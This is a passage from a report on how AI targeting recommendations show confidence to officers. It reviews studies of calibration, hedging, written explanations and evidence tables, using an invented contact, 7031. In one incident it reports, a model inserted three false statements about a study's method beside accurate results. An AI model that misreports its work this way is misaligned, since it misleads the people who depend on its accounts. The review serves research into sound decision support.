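An officer who approved everything without reading it would be right 70 times, so the readers of prose gain almost nothing by reading. They also approve nine more unsound strikes than the other group. Telling them to be more sceptical would not solve the problem. If their d-prime stayed at 0.56 and they rejected half of the unsound recommendations, they would also reject about 20 of the 70 sound ones and be right only 65 times.

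The case illustrates the objection to prose but doesn't prove it. The objection assumes that scores help people reject bad advice, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described in section 2, confidence figures did not make people's decisions more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result and attributes it to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones that have the same level of confidence.

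Many studies ask readers to rate how likely an answer is to be right, instead of asking whether they accept it. Researchers can then measure discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a d-prime of 1.28 corresponds to an AUC of 0.82, and a d-prime of 0.56 corresponds to an AUC of 0.65.

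### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers could judge a language model's confidence from its writing. In their first experiment, 122 Americans recruited online each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants could not see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions.

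| Model | AUC of the model's token probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These readers discriminated less well than the invented readers of assured prose, whose AUC was 0.65. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the token probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the model too much. The choice of questions may explain part of this excess trust. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better performance would tend to guess too high. But this doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because a reader who rates every answer 20 points too high can still rank the answers correctly.

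In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. People's estimates rose with each step in stated confidence, so they noticed the hedges. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and those without reasons had about nine.

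The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for explanations without reasons. Both were close to chance, partly because the experimenters had varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was. The result is still a reason for caution about the 120-word recommendation for 7031, because its length alone could make an officer more confident in it.

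The researchers then simulated what would happen if the wording did match the model's confidence. They kept only responses in which "not sure" accompanied a low token probability, "somewhat sure" a middling one and "sure" a high one. For all three models, readers' calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. Because the simulation reused answers already collected, it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be. But it suggests that prose can convey confidence if developers get the model to use wording that matches its confidence.

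Better wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39% of the same cases. Like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they could recognise a doubtful answer but seldom had a better one.

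### Hedges in newer models

Earlier work had shown that people act on a model's hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "It is likely it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The task was a simulated trivia game without real model answers, so the results show how people read the phrases but not whether models use them well. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) also found that people rely on whatever confidence a model expresses.

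In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues tested whether models hedge the answers they get wrong. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, without asking them to state their confidence. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

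Two choices in the study may make the models look worse. The raters did not count "likely" as a hedge, though they ranked it below words such as "definitely" when they calculated the AUC. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The five models are also weaker than the best commercial ones.

The same study also tested the models on questions with the main subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" An officer in a hurry in a command centre might similarly type "Is it still descending?" with several aircraft on the map. Only 34% of the models' responses were requests for clarification or refusals to answer. Of the remaining answers, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions, but the wrong answers included hedges about as rarely as before. Only 6% of the answers mentioned the missing information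 or stated what the model had assumed.

A model might use hedges consistently even if its usage doesn't match people's. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated how well the sentences containing it agreed with the model's other answers to the same questions.

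Most phrases corresponded to similar levels of agreement, so a model's "possibly" and "probably" could mean nearly the same thing. The meanings also shifted between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's phrases to predict its agreement, their predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 on questions from a different set. Developers who learn what a model's "likely" means in a naval exercise therefore can't assume that it means the same in a land campaign.

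Models that reason at length may sound more careful without being less confident. Gani and colleagues compared two small models before and after training on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the assertiveness of the Llama model's text fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The training added hesitation and self-correction to the text. An officer reading the model's reasoning could mistake that hesitation for doubt about the target.

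Readers can also overlook a doubt that the model expresses. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers read models' replies to false statements. Some replies objected indirectly or mixed objection with agreement, and most forms of objection did not reliably convey to readers that the statement was wrong. If an officer asks for a recommendation that treats 7031 as an F-14, the officer may overlook a mild remark in the third sentence that nobody has confirmed its type.

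### Stated percentages

Models do better when they have to give a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from early 2026 or earlier to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their chance of being right. Some questions were impossible to answer without local knowledge, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103. One human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

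A model's stated percentage can help predict whether it will succeed, even on problems at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures and then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.71. It had given all 87 at least a 50% chance, which makes the successes harder to separate from the failures.

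The results are less encouraging for work with large files of documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial records, three times each. The models saw either only the relevant documents or a whole folder that mixed those documents with others. All six models were less accurate when given the whole folder, a task that resembles searching for facts about a target.

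With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, and 83% of them were right. Relabelling every 98 as 83 would improve its calibration but would not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better at separating the two. When it had the whole folder, 89% of the answers it rated at 90 or more were right, compared with 65% of those it rated in the 80s and one of the six it rated below 60. All five answers it rated in the 60s and 70s were also right, which doesn't fit the pattern, but the samples were small.

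Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, and a provisional rescoring reduced the figure to about 50%. The true share is therefore uncertain, but many confident errors remained under every scoring Sánchez tried.

Sánchez also reports that Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, combined accurate tables of results with three false statements about how the study worked, with no obvious change of tone. He noticed the false statements only because they conflicted with what he knew of the design. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows how correct figures can make a false explanation beside them more believable.

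On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. If a targeting system showed the same pattern and sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, it would send the wrong ones. Judging age from writing is a narrow task, but inferring a pilot's intent from a flight path also means judging a person from indirect signs, so developers should test confidence on intent separately.

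### Right once and right every time

A high average can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar versions. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar versions. They got at least one of four tries right on every group, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

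Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. One question was how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A similar task would be counting the vehicles with their engines running in a satellite image. The finding matters most if the chat model examines images itself. In Maven, separate computer-vision models draw the boxes, so the chat model can work from their labels.

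Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had failed, so the models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general than they did on the exam. But even a model that is right 97% of the time makes three errors in 100 recommendations, and an officer needs a way to find them.

A single paragraph about 7031 doesn't show that the model would have written "civilian" on another try, but software could ask the question several times in different words and warn the officer if the answers conflict. This check would miss any mistake that the model makes every time. A second model from another company would catch only some of these mistakes, since Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions.

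### Training models to match their words to their accuracy

Developers can change the reward that makes guessing free. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier score to the usual point for a right answer. In its simplest form, with *p* for the stated confidence and *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (p − y)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is now 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.09 if it stated 30%. If a model is right 70% of the time on a type of question, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70% and 0.41 when it states 99%. The researchers prove that a reward of this kind favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated, and they report that training with it improved both. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a similar scoring rule directly to the tokens in which a model writes its percentage.

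The reward affects only the confidence levels that the model writes during training. If the model nearly always writes "98%", training will seldom reinforce "70%", even when "70%" would have received a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes adding an earlier training stage in which the model learns from examples to use a more suitable range of numbers.

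Other methods work on a model's internal calculations or on the reward model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the model and steers the stated percentage towards it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers altered reward models to favour confident answers more strongly when they were right, which doubled the calibration of one of the reward models. This addresses the effect of preference training at its source, but it helps only if training with the improved reward model also improves the language model.

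Fewer methods address the wording itself. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues (2025) trained models to match their hedging to their internal uncertainty, and the match improved. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the hedges in its finished answer to fit a separate measure of confidence. The rewritten answers were consistently better than those from models that were only told to express their uncertainty, but the hedges can be only as accurate as that measure. In Gani and colleagues' tests, asking reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully barely changed the match between their tone and their internal confidence.

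Training a model to match its confidence to its accuracy requires many answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Such answers are easy to obtain for trivia and mathematics. For strikes, armed forces would have to get them largely from exercises, which have the limits described in section 7.

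## Whether written reasons help people reject bad advice

Supporters of written recommendations hope officers will find a language model's mistakes by checking its reasons against the sensor data, even when its tone gives no clue to its accuracy. Critics fear that reasons make any conclusion easier to accept, since a model can write them as easily for a wrong conclusion as for a right one.

If written reasons help people notice errors, people who read them should accept fewer wrong recommendations and about as many right ones. If the reasons mainly persuade, people should accept more of both.

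### Doctors and chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written reasons help people reject bad advice. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, software suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Three radiologists had checked the suggestions, and the researchers chose cases so that 70% were right.

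Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four forms. One form gave only the software's suggestion. The others added a written explanation, a heat map, or both. The heat map coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the software. The researchers presented the four forms as different AI models, although the same image classifier made all the suggestions. The model that wrote the explanations was trained on radiologists' reports. It wrote a reason to support whatever finding the classifier suggested, even when the finding was wrong.

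When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four forms. Participants agreed with the software 67.3% of the time when they read an explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other forms. The explanations seem to have persuaded participants more than they helped them detect errors.

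The effect is modest. Among 100 recommendations of which 30 are unsound, a gap of 6 or 7 points means officers accept about two more of the unsound ones, compared with nine in the invented example in section 8. If text leads officers to accept two more bad recommendations and two more good ones, their overall accuracy stays the same, but a commander who considers shooting down an airliner ten times worse than missing an attacker would be much worse off.

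The radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, participants who read it were 10.1% more likely to agree with the software than those who saw no explanation. In one such case, the software wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave reasons that the radiologists rated highly. Accurate reasons for engaging 7031 could mislead an officer in the same way.

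Participants did spend time on the text, and they liked it:

| What participants saw | Average time per case | Average preference rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 36.0 seconds | 2.98 |
| With heat map | 39.6 seconds | 3.11 |
| With text | 42.8 seconds | 1.85 |
| With both | 43.1 seconds | 2.05 |

Participants spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, so they don't seem to have stopped to examine the faulty ones. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. As with the map displays in section 3, people's preferences were a poor predictor of what helped them.

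The experiment does not compare prose with scores, because a heat map shows where the software found its evidence, not how likely the software is to be right. Across all the wrong suggestions, the drops were significant only relative to the forms with a heat map, not relative to the suggestion alone. Some effects also lost significance when Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The clinicians had the X-ray in front of them and could form their own opinion, while an officer approving a strike may see only a summary.

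Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then after seeing an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six aids, including a written explanation and a display of confidence levels. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion alone led people to give up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own, so people can rely too much on an AI even when it gives no written reasons.

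The confidence display significantly improved accuracy. The paper's abstract reports that the written explanation did too, but its detailed results do not. Only 18 people used each aid, and they had already considered each question twice, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring a number to text.

### Software that explains its plans

Military researchers studied written reasons before language models became common. They used *agents*, programs that plan for a team of vehicles and propose actions to a human operator. An agent is *transparent* if the operator can understand what it is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen.

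Early results were encouraging. Mercado and colleagues found that more transparency improved operators' performance without slowing them down or adding to their workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies with similar results. Operators' trust in the agents rose with transparency, but it stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty. Information about uncertainty should sometimes make people more doubtful, so this is not necessarily a fault.

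Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that a little more information could undo the benefit. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited through a Florida university each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city while watching camera feeds for threats. At 18 points, an agent suggested leaving the planned route, and six of these suggestions were wrong. Messages from a commander gave everyone the information needed to spot the wrong ones, such as news that a hazard on the map had cleared.

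One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw a reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours earlier the report had arrived. In a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the planned one. The agent's reasons were also longer, listing each hazard and how much weight the agent gave it.

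| What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No reason | 1.00 | about 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Reason | 0.90 | about 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Reason and age of report | 1.50 | about 3.1 | 1.3 |

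The rejections in the second experiment follow from the groups' overall scores. The d-prime values are rough because they come from group averages.

In the first experiment, participants who saw a short reason accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions, while rejecting hardly any more of the right ones. They also took no longer to decide. These results fit the hope that written reasons help people reject bad advice, probably because the reason named a particular hazard that participants could compare with the commander's latest message. The reason was a few words stating a fact, much shorter and less argumentative than the paragraph about 7031.

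Adding the age of the report removed most of the gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that this information created ambiguity. A participant who learned that a report of a possible bomb was four hours old still had to guess whether the bomb was there. For the same reason, an ellipse that has grown around 7031 may help an officer more than the words "last seen one minute ago".

The group that performed best in the first experiment also trusted the agent least. On a scale from 12 to 84, that group's average trust rating was 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group given no reasons and 61.6 for the group that saw the age of the report. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically significant. Participants in the best-performing group may have trusted the agent less because they caught more of its mistakes.

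In the second experiment, reasons had no significant effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Even the group without reasons accepted only one on average. But all three groups rejected three or four of the 12 right suggestions, so the fuller map seems to have made people more sceptical generally without making them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because participants in the second also had more hazards to weigh, but the results suggest that a written reason helps most when it supplies something missing from the rest of the display. An officer who can already see 7031's altitude, its position and its failure to reply may learn little from a paragraph that repeats them.

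### Reasons that are cheap to check

Research outside the military also points both ways. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

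Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, offer an explanation that fits both results. They argue that reasons help only when they make an answer easier to check. Finding the way through a large maze can take minutes, but checking whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall takes seconds. A paragraph arguing that the exit is probably on the left would save no work, because the reader would still have to solve the maze to check the claim.

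The argument treats checking as a matter of costs and benefits. A check is worth making if

chance that the advice is wrong × share of errors the check would catch × cost of accepting an error > cost of the check

Suppose that 30% of the advice is wrong, a check would catch half of the errors, and a participant in an experiment values a correct answer at one minute of effort. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 seconds of effort. The participant will therefore skip a check that takes 20 seconds, but will make it if a written reason shortens it to five.

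An officer approving a strike has far more to lose, so by this rule almost any useful check is worth the effort. Time is more often the limit, and quicker checks still help because more of them fit into the minutes available. The rule also holds only if people sensibly weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose, which the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" may not have done.

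The heat map results in the X-ray experiment fit this account. A doctor can quickly see that the software has coloured the wrong part of the chest. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful. Their ratings of written explanations showed no such pattern.

Applied to the recommendation for 7031, the argument separates reasons that an officer can check quickly from those that need a fresh judgement:

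| Reason for engaging | Where the officer could check it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to the identification query | The record of queries and replies | Whether the transponder has failed |
| Outside the civilian corridor | The map, if it shows the ellipse | Whether the aircraft is inside after all (a 20% chance) |
| Descending | The altitude readings | Whether it is attacking or landing |
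| "A clear pattern of hostile behaviour" | Nowhere on the display | Whether the pattern is hostile |

The first three reasons are easy to check, but confirming them would not rule out an airliner. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, which the officer could test only by identifying the aircraft again from the beginning. So a reason should be both easy to check and important to the conclusion. "No civilian flight plan matches" would meet both conditions. In the example in section 6, finding a match lowered the chance that the aircraft was hostile from 70% to 11%.

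### Quoting the evidence

A quiz tournament offers some evidence on reasons that readers can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams that included AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

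The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from an AI. They were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. A player can check such an explanation by rereading the question.

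On one question, one AI agreed with the team's answer and stated 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it quoted the question, so they switched to its answer, which was correct. In general, players who relied on the confidence figures were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because figures from different systems did not mean the same thing.

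But players sometimes judged explanations by superficial features. The best predictors of whether an AI's answer was right were how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The best predictors of players' choices included whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%). Only grounding in the evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. An officer could therefore trust a language model that quotes sensor readings even if the quotations do not support its conclusion.

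The tournament teams also settled on an answer before seeing the AI's, so they had an opinion of their own to compare with it. Staff in a command centre may not have one. Even so, when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so systems that cited clues may also have given better answers or worked on easier questions.

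### When another model reads the reasons

*Quality Without Usefulness* also tested whether explanations improve decisions, but it used language models as judges instead of people. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgements from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 about forecasts of a household's electricity use. The results don't show how officers read, but they are relevant to software in which a second model reviews a written recommendation before an officer sees it.

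The explanations, written by the same two models, did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the judges estimated how large a forecast's error would be. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with an explanation written for a different week. Both kinds of explanation slightly raised the judges' stated confidence, although the evidence of this effect was borderline for the mismatched explanations.

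The most worrying result came from a task with faulty data. The researchers altered the record of past electricity use so that use looked unusually low in cold weeks and unusually high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting program on it. The explanations accurately described how the program had reached its forecasts, but the forecasts were unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one.

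The share of sound forecasts that the judges called reliable also rose slightly, from 95.0% to 98.3%. Their d-prime, which measures how well they told good forecasts from bad ones, was about 1.1 with or without the text. The explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to approve any forecast, good or bad.

Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might detect more of the faulty data. But the same failure could occur with 7031 if a misaligned radar showed the aircraft in the wrong place. The recommendation would describe the false position accurately, and a reviewing model that compared the text only with the radar track would find no discrepancy. The reviewing model would need another source, such as a second radar or the civilian flight plans, to catch the error.

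## Combining prose with evidence tables and calibrated scores

An officer is more likely to suspect a misaligned radar if the recommendation shows which facts came from it. The 120-word paragraph about contact 7031 gives no source for the aircraft's position or descent. A hybrid output can include sources and other details that the paragraph omits.

### Contact 7031, field by field

Here is an invented hybrid for 7031, set beside the paragraph from section 1:

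| Field | Hybrid output | Original paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Contact 7031 is likely hostile, but compare it with civilian flight plans before engaging. | "Probably hostile"; approve an engagement |
| Likelihood | Likely (71%): 71 of 100 similar contacts in exercises were hostile | "Probably", with no number |
| Evidence rating | Low: only two sensors, and two checks missing | "A clear pattern of hostile behaviour" |
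| Supports | No reply to identification query (interrogator, 40 seconds ago). Descending (radar 1, 4 seconds ago). About 1 km outside civilian corridor (radar 1, 4 seconds ago). | The same three facts, without the distance or any ages |
| Contradicts | 20% chance that it is inside the corridor (radar 1, 4 seconds ago) | "An innocent explanation", not described |
| Unknown | Whether a civilian flight plan matches. Whether the pilot would answer a radio warning. | Left out |
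| Assumptions | Its transponder works. Radar 1 is aligned. Hostile aircraft are as common here as in the exercises. | Left out |
| What would change it | A flight-plan match would lower the likelihood to 12%; no match would raise it to 96%. | Left out |

The last row repeats the flight-plan calculation from section 6, starting from 71% instead of 70%. For a commander whose threshold is 91%, that one check determines the decision, because 71% is below the threshold and 96% is above it. The officer can also tell from the low evidence rating that a quick check could change the 71% a great deal, although the rating itself doesn't lower the number.

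At about 120 words, the hybrid takes no longer to read than the paragraph.

The hybrid lacks the paragraph's warning that time is running out. Designers could add a "decide by" field showing how long the officer has before the aircraft could attack. Without it, an officer might spend too long on the flight plans.

### Filling the fields

The likelihood should come from a classifier that engineers have tested against known outcomes, and ordinary software can add the matching word. If nobody has tested the classifier on this kind of contact, the field should read "no tested score". A language model could supply a percentage that looks just as authoritative, but it might be nearly the same for every contact, like the confidence levels GPT-5.6 Sol gave in section 8.

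Software should copy each piece of evidence into the table from a stored record, such as the radar's track file, along with its time and a link to the record. A language model can help find relevant intelligence reports, but the table should quote them directly. As with the checklists in section 4, ordinary software should fill in the unknowns from a fixed list of required checks. The model should write the conclusion last, using only the completed table. A program can then reject any sentence that includes a fact missing from the table.

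If one model instead writes the argument and then fills in the table, it could leave the flight plans out of both, or enter "none" under contradicting evidence. The officer would then read the same one-sided argument twice, the second time in a table that looks like the result of checking the evidence.

Models can also be poor at explaining their own uncertainty. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge claims against two pieces of evidence and explain how certain they were. To test the explanations, the researchers inserted random words into the text. Some words changed a model's uncertainty much more than others, so an accurate explanation should mention those words more often. When simply asked for an explanation, the models mentioned them slightly less often, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.13.

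The researchers then had software pick out the most important agreements and conflicts in the text and give them to the model before it wrote. The correlations became positive but small, at most about 0.10, and the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the agreements and conflicts the model was given. Larger models may do better, but the table should stay on the screen beside the prose because a model can omit a conflict it was given.

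Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Explanations from the new method came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but two of the three explanations came from versions of that method, so random ranking would have given 67%. The method did a little better on helpfulness, at 73%. Readers' approval would be weak evidence in any case, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) gives this warning in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study.

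### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of this kind on people who had to make decisions. They showed 208 online participants an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use each verdict or call for more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the screen. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

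| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. D-prime, calculated from these averages, is about 1.0 in all three groups, so explaining the uncertainty did not noticeably help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

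Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant had the documents. It does show that people will open evidence if it is close at hand. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies the researchers cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside pages.

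The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. An officer could likewise trust "1 km outside the corridor" because it is a number. The source and age listed beside the figure give the officer a better basis for judging its reliability.

The last column of the table shows that people who had an explanation to read opened fewer documents, which is a reason to be cautious about adding fields. With 17 seconds for each target, as in section 5's busiest case, an officer reading the hybrid for 7031 would run out of time partway through the contradicting evidence and never reach the missing checks. Designers should therefore move the unknowns and the last row up to follow the likelihood. The conclusion, likelihood, unknowns and last row come to about 60 words, and the other fields can go below them for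 officers with more time.

### Tables in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have used evidence tables for decades. The best known is part of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. The possible conclusions head the columns and the evidence fills the rows. In each cell, the analyst marks whether the evidence is consistent with the conclusion, then chooses the conclusion with the fewest inconsistent marks. Several countries' intelligence services promote the method, but *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) notes that it has received little testing.

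The results so far are mostly disappointing. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which 25 of 50 analysts learned and then used Heuer's procedure. They were no more accurate than the others. But 80% of the untrained analysts drew a similar table without being told to, so the trial mainly tested the procedure and provides less evidence about tables themselves.

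Dhami and colleagues then tested the layout directly by giving 161 university students and staff two possible conclusions and 12 items of evidence, arranged in one of three ways. The researchers had chosen the evidence so that people who counted only the supporting items would pick a different conclusion from people who also considered the contradicting ones.

| Layout | Apparently counted only supporting evidence |
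|---|---|
| Heuer's table, with conclusions in columns | 62% |
| Table with conclusions in rows | 39% |
| A paragraph for each conclusion | 67% |

Heuer's table was hardly better than prose, but swapping its rows and columns helped. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to read along a row and finish with one conclusion before starting the next. No layout made people more sensitive to the credibility of the evidence. In each group, about three-quarters of the people whose answers could be tested for this changed their conclusion when the credibility changed.

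Unlike the written recommendation for 7031, the paragraphs in this experiment covered both conclusions and the evidence against each. The experiment therefore compares layouts with the same content, and a table might have a larger advantage over one-sided prose.

Professionals may also need less help. When 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets used Heuer's table on similar problems, only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The study did not test them with another layout, so their better results may be due more to training or experience than to the table.

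With the conclusions in rows, the evidence about 7031 looks like this:

| | No reply | Descending | Probably outside corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Airliner | Needs a failed transponder | Fits, if it is landing | Needs an aircraft off its route |

An officer reading the second row can see that an airliner would need to have a failed transponder and be off its route, unless the position is wrong.

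### The same evidence counted twice

Heuer's method has another weakness that any evidence table can share. Dhami and colleagues point out that going through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from asking whether the items depend on each other. The descent and position of 7031 both come from radar 1, so one fault could make both wrong. An officer who saw them in separate rows, with no sources listed, might think each confirmed the other.

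The original paragraph makes a worse mistake. After listing the aircraft's silence, descent and position, it adds that the classification model "also" rates the contact as probably hostile. But the model based its score on those same three facts. In section 2's invented classifier, the three facts add 2.5 to a starting value of −1.6. Counting them twice gives:

−1.6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 3.4

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.4)) = 0.97

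This error alone would take the contact past the 0.91 threshold. The hybrid avoids this by showing the score above the evidence as a summary, never as another row. Software can also group the rows by original sensor, which is especially useful for intelligence reports because three reports may repeat one intercepted message.

### Percentages and highlighting

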